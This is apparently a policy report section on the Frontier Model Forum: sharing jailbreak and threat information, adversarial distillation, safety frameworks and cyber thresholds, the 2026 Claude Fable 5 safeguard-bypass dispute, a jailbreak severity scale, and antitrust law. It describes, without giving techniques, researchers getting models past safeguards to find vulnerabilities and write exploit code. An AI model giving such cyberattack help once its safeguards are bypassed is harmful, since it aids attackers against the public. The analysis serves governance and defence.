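Even a small channel could be valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw affects every company's model, and each company has a 10% chance of finding it in any given month, independently of the others. If *n* companies share everything they find, the chance that all of them know about the flaw by the end of the month is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Companies that pool | Chance of a discovery within a month | Average wait for a discovery |
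|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 months |
| 6 | 47% | 2.1 months |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 months |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. Going from one company to six shortens the average wait by almost eight months, while going from six to ten shortens it by about two and a half weeks. New members still gain a great deal by joining, because each one's wait falls from 10 months to 1.5.

The example assumes that companies find flaws independently. If they use the same testing methods or hire the same outside testers, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. If all six always found or missed the same flaws, pooling would add nothing and the chance would stay at 10%. A body therefore gains more from members that test in different ways than from members that merely test a lot. The example also assumes that the flaw is common to all the models. Knowing about a fault in one company's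 login system may not help the others.

The same arithmetic shows why a company might be tempted to free-ride. Suppose one of the six companies reads every warning but never sends one. Its chance of knowing about the flaw is still 47%, since it has its own discoveries and those of the other five. The chance for each of the other five falls to 41%. The silent company loses nothing and may gain an advantage over its rivals. If all six do the same, each has only its own 10% chance of finding the flaw.

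### Why a member may keep quiet

A company that finds a flaw has paid for the testing, and sharing the result gives its rivals the benefit for free. If the company fixes its own model without telling them, it can offer customers a safer product than its rivals can. A bank choosing between two AI models, for example, might pay more for the one with fewer known weaknesses.

Admitting a flaw can also damage a company's reputation. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood attacks by outside testers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, so acknowledging a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. A written record creates legal risk too, because an injured person could use it to argue that the company knew about the danger and was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability explains why some developers don't answer researchers who report jailbreaks. The same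 fear could discourage a developer from writing to its rivals.

Confidentiality contracts are another obstacle to sharing this information. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to find jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. These agreements don't clearly allow a researcher who finds a flaw in both companies' models to tell the second company, which may then learn of the flaw only if the first company chooses to share it.

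The best reason for a company not to warn others about a jailbreak is that a detailed warning also helps attackers. The warning has to include enough information for the recipient to reproduce the jailbreak, so a criminal who got hold of it could do the same. A company might reasonably fix its own model first and warn the others later, but the other companies' users remain exposed in the meantime.

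The drawbacks of sharing depend on the type of information. A warning about a hostile group that has been probing several companies' systems embarrasses nobody, and the sender may get useful information in return. A report on a flaw in the sender's own safeguards could drive away customers. Members will probably share information about threats more readily than about vulnerabilities in their own products, though the Forum hasn't published figures for each type to confirm this.

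A dispute in June 2026 shows how much a company can lose when others learn of a weakness in its model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a fellow Forum member and a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of the model's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials about its findings on June 11, and at least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

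Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the finding was. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still built a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also makes the model refuse harmless requests from programmers more often.

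Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was to blame for the shutdown because it had dismissed the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

Neither account mentions the Forum's channel, so it is unclear whether Amazon used it before calling officials. Either way, the affair gives a member company reason to hesitate before telling rivals about a weakness, because they might take it to the government before the company has had time to respond.

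A good rule would require members to tell the affected developer first and give it a short, fixed time to respond, except in emergencies. A ban on telling governments would be a bad solution because it would let a group of companies hide a danger from the public. In cybersecurity, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has since 1988 received reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and arranged for publication after a delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearing house for jailbreaks.

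### The campaign against adversarial distillation

In spring 2026, members were also using the Forum to counter adversarial distillation, the unauthorised training of one model on another's outputs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) first reported this on April 6, citing people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment (full text republished by Hindustan Times).

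In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher" and acquires much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. The technique is common and usually legitimate. Developers use it, for instance, to make versions of their own models that are small enough to run on a phone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the quality of an unauthorised copy depends partly on how many of the teacher's answers the copier obtains and how much computing power the copier has.

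Pooling information could help because each developer sees only the traffic to its own models. If Anthropic works out which organisation is behind a set of suspicious accounts and tells OpenAI and Google, they can look for it among their own customers. Cybersecurity companies regularly exchange information about attackers for this reason.

Meserole made the security case to Congress by describing two dangers. Foreign rivals could advance their own AI faster and let state-backed hackers use it against the United States. And if a developer releases a distilled model openly, criminals anywhere can use its abilities without safeguards. He also claimed that no effort to protect critical infrastructure would be effective without action on distillation. That claim is too strong, since repairing vulnerable software in a power station protects it whatever model an attacker uses.

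The main objection is that the campaign also protects members' revenue. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented it mainly as an attempt to defend a commercial edge against Chinese rivals that were eroding American companies' pricing power. US developers have invested enormous sums expecting customers to pay for access to their models, and a cheap copy threatens that investment even if the copy is safe.

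A copy with excellent safeguards would pose much less danger of misuse by criminals, but the original developer would still lose customers. The members' terms of service forbid such a copy as well as one without safeguards, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that members treat the two differently. So commercial interest must explain at least part of the effort. The security concern may still be valid, but the Forum should therefore have to show how much safety the exchange provides.

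The evidence on this is limited. The three companies can count large-scale requests that look like distillation, but Bloomberg noted that they hadn't shown how much of China's progress in AI depends on it. Stopping distillation would barely delay dangerous abilities from reaching open-weight models if that progress depends on it very little, but the benefit could be considerable if it depends on it a lot. As a hypothetical example, if ending distillation lengthened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from three months to six, defenders would have twice as long to prepare for each new capability.

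Shared warnings can also be mistaken. According to the Frontier Model Forum, adversarial distillation is hard to detect because every method the Forum describes also has harmless uses. A university that sends a model thousands of questions for a study may look much like a company copying the model. If one developer wrongly blocks the university, it can turn to another, but if three developers act on the same mistaken warning, it may lose access to most of the leading models at once. Recipients should therefore check a warning against their own evidence before they block anyone, and people they block should be able to appeal.

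For now, uncertainty about antitrust law limits how much the companies exchange, Bloomberg's sources said.

### What the financial sector's experience suggests

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is one of the oldest and largest organisations of this kind. The financial industry created it in 1999 in response to a US presidential directive and has run it ever since. FS-ISAC's *Year in Review 2025* reports more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries.

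Much of FS-ISAC's work is giving members fast, practical warnings. Within hours of a serious incident being announced, it holds a call where members can hear from primary sources and get advice on protecting themselves. Two of its reports on North Koreans who fraudulently seek remote IT jobs helped a member identify an impostor who had applied for 12 positions there. FS-ISAC chose these examples to promote its work, so they show that warnings can help but not how often they do.

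In FS-ISAC's *Intelligence Sharing 2.0*, Jerry Perullo, a former chairman, attributes the centre's success to its independence. Other companies, including competitors, held more useful information about cybercriminals than governments did. Because no government ran the centre, multinational firms could join and compare attacks across borders. Perullo adds that by 2010 regulators and auditors were citing information sharing as a key safeguard, which gave firms another reason to join. It was a weaker reason to contribute, since a bank could show an auditor its membership without ever having sent a warning.

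*Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013) takes a much less favourable view of the same organisation. In its mathematical model, each firm divides a fixed security budget between protective technology and a membership fee, and chooses what fraction of its security information to share. The centre analyses what it receives and sends useful information back. How much a firm gets back depends on its fee and on the total that all members contribute. Sharing can also hurt a firm's profits, so each does better by leaving it to the others. The paper concludes that voluntary membership rules like FS-ISAC's can lead either to free-riding or to no sharing at all.

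The paper also points to breaches at several financial companies, including the payment processor Heartland, which announced in January 2009 that hackers had got into its systems. The attackers used methods that were already well known, and the paper says all the companies are FS-ISAC members. This is weaker evidence than the model, because some of the companies may have joined after their breaches. Even those that were already members may have received a good warning and failed to act on it. A fair test would compare breaches at members with breaches at similar firms that hadn't joined.

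Actual participation seems to be better than the model's worst case. FS-ISAC's review doesn't give the share of members that contribute, but RH-ISAC, the equivalent centre for retailers and hotels, does. Its *Year in Review 2025* (2026) reports that 59% of members actively shared information in 2025, and 96% engaged in its activities in some way. The 59% figure doesn't measure the quality of what members shared, and a member that sends one trivial warning a year might count as active.

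Unlike a centre with hundreds of members, a club of six cannot tolerate many silent ones. If a similar proportion of the Forum's members contributed, about four would send warnings and two would only read them. In the earlier example, the four contributors would each have a 34% chance of learning about the flaw within a month, down from 47%. The two silent members would each have a 41% chance, because they would see the contributors' findings as well as their own, so the contributors would have good reason to feel cheated.

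Liu and colleagues propose to fix this by combining membership with insurance, which would give firms an incentive to share and compensate them if an attack succeeds. In their model, every firm can end up better off if the scheme also redistributes some of the gains. They tested the idea only in a simulation. The scheme would be harder to apply to AI developers, because insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing cover for a catastrophe.

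A cruder remedy is to send fewer warnings to members that contribute none. This works for a newsletter on general trends but is dangerous for an urgent flaw. If the Forum withheld news of a serious jailbreak from a member that shares no warnings, that member's model would stay vulnerable and the public would bear the risk. The Forum could instead send urgent warnings to all members and reserve its other benefits, such as test datasets and shared tools, for those that contribute.

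A bank that warns others about a criminal group is usually describing someone else's wrongdoing, but an AI developer that shares a jailbreak is often describing a defect in its own product. FS-ISAC's record is therefore more encouraging for the Forum's work on threats than for its work on vulnerabilities.

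## Agreeing on norms of conduct

An industry body can turn the practices of a few companies into a norm that customers, governments and other developers expect everyone to follow. Specialists from member firms compare their methods, and the body publishes guidance based on the methods they share. A standards organisation may then turn the guidance into a precise standard that laws and contracts can refer to.

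The frontier AI framework, a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, has covered much of this path in about three years. More people gained a say at each step, but individual companies still decide how much danger is acceptable.

### From the Seoul commitments to shared guidance

Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic called its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies. Four more had joined by December 2025, but only twelve companies had published a policy by then: the six members of the Frontier Model Forum plus Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

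Under the commitments, a framework identifies the main risks, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, explains how the developer will test for them, and sets out extra safeguards for models that reach a threshold. Two companies can do all of this and still set very different thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum made its main contribution later. In August 2024 it reported that it had begun to convene a standing group of its members' cyber specialists to compare threats, tests and safeguards, as it already did for biology. That November it published a brief on the components of a safety framework. Between April 2025 and February 2026 it published five technical reports, which covered capability tests, thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cyber risks.

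The Forum has done more to compare and spread frontier AI frameworks than to invent them. Meserole's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* credits it with a key role in pioneering them, which is generous, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs about a year before the Forum's first brief on the subject.

### What the technical reports settle

The Frontier Model Forum's reports give developers a common structure. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) recommends frameworks especially for risks with four features. The model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, allow. The harm could be severe and widespread, for instance tens of billions of dollars in damage. The harm could plausibly come about, even if it is unlikely. And it could happen too quickly, or be too permanent, for a developer to put right.

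Members broadly agree on three subjects that meet this description: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act on their own in dangerous ways, for example by rapidly improving themselves. Every member's framework covers at least two of them.

The frameworks also share an "if-then" procedure. Suppose tests show that a new model can give a novice practical help with making a dangerous virus. The model has crossed an enabling capability threshold, meaning it could help cause extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. The Forum calls the limit on this risk an acceptable deployment or training threshold.

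The reports describe safeguards more than they require them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers the controls that members use or are researching, along with their known weaknesses, but it does not specify which combination of controls would be enough.

### Thresholds that each firm sets for itself

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to a common threshold in February 2026, when it published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. It found that members' cyber thresholds were mostly variations on two ideas. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out a whole attack without human involvement. The Forum called this an emerging consensus, but the firms' own wording still varied a good deal as of January 2026.

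| Developer | A model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (one of three) | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, from start to finish |
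| Microsoft ("high" level) | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets |

A model that greatly helped novices but could not complete an attack by itself might cross Microsoft's threshold without crossing this Meta threshold. Even where two firms use similar words, they may apply them differently. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" help has no agreed definition, so developers have to use their own judgement, which makes their results harder to compare. It suggests agreeing on a definition.

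Members also rely on different evidence. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members have cited in their documents on cyber risk. Seven of these are cited by only one member, including SecBench, the only one listed for Microsoft, and none is cited by more than three. The list is incomplete, so the actual overlap may be larger. But even when developers run the same test, their scores can be hard to compare, because they give their models different tools and instructions.

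Another open question is which baseline to use when measuring a model's danger. A fixed baseline is what people could do at a set date, such as 2023. This keeps the standard steady, but it could stop a developer from releasing a model that adds no danger beyond what anyone can already download. The alternative is to measure only marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of the tools available now.

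If developers judge each model only by the risk it adds, small increases can build up, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose developers agreed to release a model only if it raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points. Twenty models that each added 0.09 points would all pass, yet together they would add 1.8 points.

In June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with tools already available. Some firms also made their safeguards depend on their rivals'. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it had to announce the change, confirm that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar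 provision, which included a promise to press for regulation. Google said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

These clauses give an industry body a useful role. A developer that wrongly believes a rival has dropped a safeguard may weaken its own, and the rival may then respond in kind. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current norm and share enough about their safeguards for others to rely on that promise. This would help prevent developers from weakening safeguards because of false rumours, but it wouldn't raise a norm that was already too low. A joint promise to slow development would go further, and would raise questions under competition law.

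The Forum holds that developers cannot decide alone how much risk is acceptable overall, and that the public has to take part. That is reasonable, but until someone organises a way for the public to do so, each company will keep deciding for itself.

### INCITS 594 and the step into law

Guidance from six companies carries more weight if a recognised standards organisation adopts it. The Frontier Model Forum has tried to contribute its work to standard-setting. Its September 2025 comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on the consensus it had developed through its technical reports.

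The more direct attempt is INCITS 594, a proposed American standard called *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. It is being developed by the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which is accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the standard will cover the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. Meserole publicly supported the project and was due to moderate a session on it in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

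The project is at an early stage. Its INCITS page is dated May 14, 2026, and Meserole cited it in his June testimony to Congress. On June 16, ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. The project's number, 594-202x, still has a placeholder for the year. INCITS has apparently not published a draft since the invitation, so developers cannot yet comply with the standard.

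This step brings people outside the Forum into writing the norm. The Forum's members can keep a sentence they dislike out of a Forum report, but on an open committee they have to persuade customers, academics and critics as well. A U.S. standard can also become the basis for an international one. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) describes this route for a different AI standard. The INCITS committee on AI represents the United States in the international subcommittee for AI standards and can propose an American draft there, but the text then depends on international consensus. INCITS 594 could in principle take the same route.

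Once INCITS finishes the standard, a hospital could write it into its contract with an AI supplier, and the supplier would breach the contract by not following the standard. A legislature could also treat compliance as evidence that a developer had taken reasonable care.

Legislators have acted without waiting for INCITS. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety reports, and an Illinois law will soon require outside auditors to evaluate their practices, WIRED reported. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, notes that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements. So a practice that companies began voluntarily in 2023 is now partly required by law. But its central terms remain undefined, and requiring companies to publish a framework does little to settle where its thresholds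 should be.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

When US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company and the government had no agreed way to judge the severity of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, Fortune, 2026) gives the fullest account of who told whom. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call they had arranged about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models. This part of the account relies on two people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to show that the company did not set out to harm Anthropic. A separate Reuters report,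 *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (The Straits Times), confirms that Jassy was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with officials.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and the related model Mythos, without giving details of the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A senior White House official describes the export controls as a last resort in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. The letter imposing the controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

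Much of the argument was about whether the finding counted as a jailbreak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the problem was limited and specific, and did not remove all the model's restrictions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The administration treated the finding as a national security threat. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* said it was still unknown whether the bypass was severe or even a jailbreak.

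An earlier case shows why it was hard to judge whether the response was proportionate. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US government did not restrict that model, but it later restricted Fable over a bypass that Anthropic described as narrow. The government may have had a reason to treat the two models differently, since an official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of capability that Mythos had set. Testers also found the GPT-5.5 bypass in a planned exercise, which is a safer way to discover a flaw. But there was no agreed scale for weighing a broad bypass of a weaker model against a narrow bypass of a stronger one.

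When Anthropic announced the model's return at the end of June, it said that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It had begun drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### The Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, with five levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). In November, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented version 1.0 of a similar scale. Five of the Forum's six members supplied statements of support for the announcement, and Meta did not. The idea went from one company's draft to Forum guidance in about four months, much faster than frontier AI frameworks did, probably because every member had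 seen in the Fable affair how much harm confusion could do.

The Forum's scale applies only to jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. An assessor gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four dimensions. Tom's Hardware describes the lowest and highest scores on each dimension.

| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing tools provide | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
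| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for a single action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding the jailbreak takes a great deal of money, special access or unusual equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope together measure severity, while the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The combined score determines a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the result, since a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new helps them little, even if it is easy to use. Developers should still deal with a flaw that scores zero, but through their ordinary security procedures.

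A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find flaws in one kind of software. The model does better than free tools, but not as well as it would without safeguards, so the jailbreak scores 1 or 2 for capability gain. It works on many programs but only for one kind of task, so it also scores 1 or 2 for scope. A novice could use it easily, which scores 3. The researchers who found it needed special access and have told only the developer, which scores 0.

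A lenient assessor's scores would total 5 out of 12, and a strict assessor's would total 7. If the line between medium and high were 6, a figure invented for this example, they would rate the same jailbreak differently. The Forum plans to test whether assessors reach similar results and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. Until then, according to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the scale.

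The rating can also change while the model stays the same. If someone posted the technique online, ease of discovery would go from 0 to 3 and the lenient total from 5 to 8. If a free tool later matched the model, capability gain would fall to 0 and the jailbreak would drop to the bottom of the scale. Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been rated severe, but today it would be rated zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

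The moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it brings back the problem of risk creep. If freely available tools become very dangerous, a jailbreak can score zero even though it gives attackers very dangerous help. The scale ranks jailbreaks by severity but doesn't measure whether the general level of danger is acceptable.

### What a scale would have changed in June

With an agreed scale, officials and Anthropic could have argued about the narrower question of whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. If officials had accepted Anthropic's later finding that weaker models could do the same, they would have put the capability gain at about zero, which on a scale like the Forum's would have meant routine repair rather than an emergency.

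Anthropic has an interest in this way of rating jailbreaks. It drafted its scale after the dispute, and the most important dimension, whether people can already get the capability elsewhere, is the one its own defence relied on. The dimension is still sensible. CNAS, which is not a developer, proposed four measures while Fable was offline, and one of them also gives a low score to capabilities that are available elsewhere. Under the CNAS proposal, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would run the assessments, so a company could not rate its own flaws.

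A scale also takes time to apply. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and others over about two weeks, but the official deadline was 90 minutes. Officials who feared an attack that weekend might have withdrawn the model whatever provisional score the jailbreak received. They would also have needed a rule connecting scores to responses. The Forum's announcement attaches no repair deadline or other duty to any rating, so a developer could accept that a jailbreak was critical and still disagree about whether to suspend the model.

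### Weak norms, late norms and norms nobody can check

An industry body that needs every member's consent tends to adopt norms that all its members already meet. Suppose six developers test their models for 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 weeks before release. All six can agree to a minimum of three weeks without changing anything. A six-week minimum would require three of them to test for longer, and any of those three could block it.

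The Frontier Model Forum's reports are open to this criticism. The Forum presents its April 2025 report on capability tests as a view of the whole field, based mainly on members' practices, and the report's table of cyber thresholds includes only those that members agree on. This approach describes fairly what companies do, but it is a poor way to find out what they ought to do. A minimum that all members already meet can still be useful, because it gives newcomers something to aim for and makes it more embarrassing for a member to later cut its testing to two weeks.

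Norms can also become outdated as models improve. The February 2026 cyber report lists Cybench among the tests that three members had used. In April, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had completed every task in Cybench, so the test could no longer distinguish Mythos from a stronger model. The Forum had warned in its February report that this happens to benchmarks. In June, Meserole told Congress that many public cyber benchmarks were close to this point, and that leading AI agents could now find new vulnerabilities on their own. Only a few months earlier, nearly every member had treated the discovery of unknown, exploitable flaws as a major warning sign.

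A formal standard is slower still, because a committee has to agree on each revision. The standard could contain lasting requirements, such as a duty to test before release, while a separate document lists the approved tests and specialists update it every few months. If industry takes too long, governments may set thresholds. An executive order of June 2, 2026, required US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*. A classified threshold may keep up with the models better, but outsiders cannot examine it.

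Outsiders have a similar problem with much of the industry's own guidance. If a developer promises to act when its model gives "meaningful" help to attackers, nobody outside the company can show that it broke the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses one. Vague descriptions of safeguards can also hide large differences between them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks, tested on four frontier models, produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. Before this test, developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor.

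Measurable thresholds have a drawback, as the Forum points out. The amount of computation used in training is easy to count but is a poor guide to danger. The probability of a catastrophe would be a much better guide, but nobody can estimate it reliably, because AI lacks nuclear engineering's long record of accidents. A precise numerical threshold could therefore give false confidence, and a developer might learn to stay just below it. Capability tests are a compromise between these two measures. An industry body could specify the test, the tools the model may use and the score that triggers action, so that outside auditors could repeat the test and check the result.

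### Vocabulary before binding rules

The best defence of the Forum's cautious guidance is that binding rules require agreed terms. When the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* appeared in December 2024, developers' tests differed in method, purpose and even terminology. The Forum called a shared understanding "a key first step". For example, a law requiring developers to report every high-severity jailbreak within three days would achieve little if each developer defined "high" differently.

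The Fable dispute supports this defence, since the government used a drastic legal power while the parties disagreed about what counted as a jailbreak. The laws in California and New York partly count against it, because legislators imposed duties without waiting for common definitions. But those duties mainly concern publication. A rule against releasing models above a certain level of danger would depend much more on an exact definition of that level.

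The defence is less convincing as an excuse for delay. The Forum published its first brief, on the meaning of "red teaming", in October 2023. In February 2026 it still listed the meaning of "significantly enable" as an open question, although several members' cyber thresholds depend on such terms. Companies have a reason to leave these terms vague, since a precise definition might stop them from releasing a profitable model.

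One practical way to test progress is to check whether two outside experts using the same definition agree on whether a model crosses a threshold. The Forum plans to run this kind of check on its jailbreak ratings. It could do the same for "significant" help by giving several assessors the same model's test results and publishing how often they agree.

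## Staying within competition law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. Such agreements usually harm customers through higher prices or worse products. An industry body brings rivals together, so its staff and members need to know which of its tasks the law permits. The law allows a good deal of joint technical work, but it may well forbid an agreement to slow AI development.

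### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains trade a little. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to hold back a model for a year does not breach it.

Price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and limiting output are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them outright and a good motive is no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the legality of an agreement to slow AI development would probably depend on which of these two standards applies, because a court could see the agreement as a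 limit on output.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. An American engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that courts seem unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry. It adds that courts might be more lenient about frontier AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers. The engineers' ban also covered every job, dangerous or not, whereas AI developers could limit a pause to models that fail a particular test.

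The European equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It lists agreements that limit production, technical development or investment as examples. Article 101 allows an exception for agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction must be indispensable, and the firms must not be able to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The last condition would be hard to meet if all the leading developers agreed to slow down.

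Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI body can recommend a minimum level of protection against jailbreaks, but if its members also agreed not to exceed it, they would be doing much the same as the carmakers.

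In the United States, both the government and private plaintiffs can sue over antitrust violations, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose an unlawful agreement among developers to slow down cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year. The subscribers would lose $120 million, and the developers would owe them $360 million. State attorneys general can bring their own cases, even if federal officials don't object to the agreement.

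### Ranking the body's tasks by legal risk

The risk depends mainly on how much a task affects what members sell and when they sell it. The details of an agreement can move a task up or down this ranking.

| Task | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging technical data on threats and flaws | Low | Each firm protects its own products and goes on competing |
| Testing one another's released models | Low | The tests reveal little about future products |
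| Writing common safety standards | Medium | A standard can shut out rivals |
| Discussing unreleased models | Medium to high | Rivals learn what is coming, and perhaps when |
| Agreeing to delay products or limit development | High | A court may condemn it outright as a limit on output |

Sharing technical threat data carries little antitrust risk, partly because US officials have said so. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, issued a joint statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies considered properly designed sharing of threat information unlikely to raise concerns. They meant information such as the technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, costs, customers or business plans.

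Most of what members send through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing channel seems to fit this description. A rival can use a set of jailbreaks to repair its own model, but learns almost nothing from them about the sender's strategy. A warning about a capability of concern is more sensitive, because if the capability appeared in an unreleased model, rivals also learn how far ahead the sender is. In a group of six, leaving out the sender's name may not hide who it is.

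When members work together against adversarial distillation, telling a rival which accounts look suspicious is ordinary threat sharing. But if several developers then agreed to refuse the same customer, they would risk an accusation of a group boycott, so each should decide separately whether to block it. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined in April 2026 to comment specifically on the members' campaign but said the department monitored the area. In his June testimony, Meserole said that clearer guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

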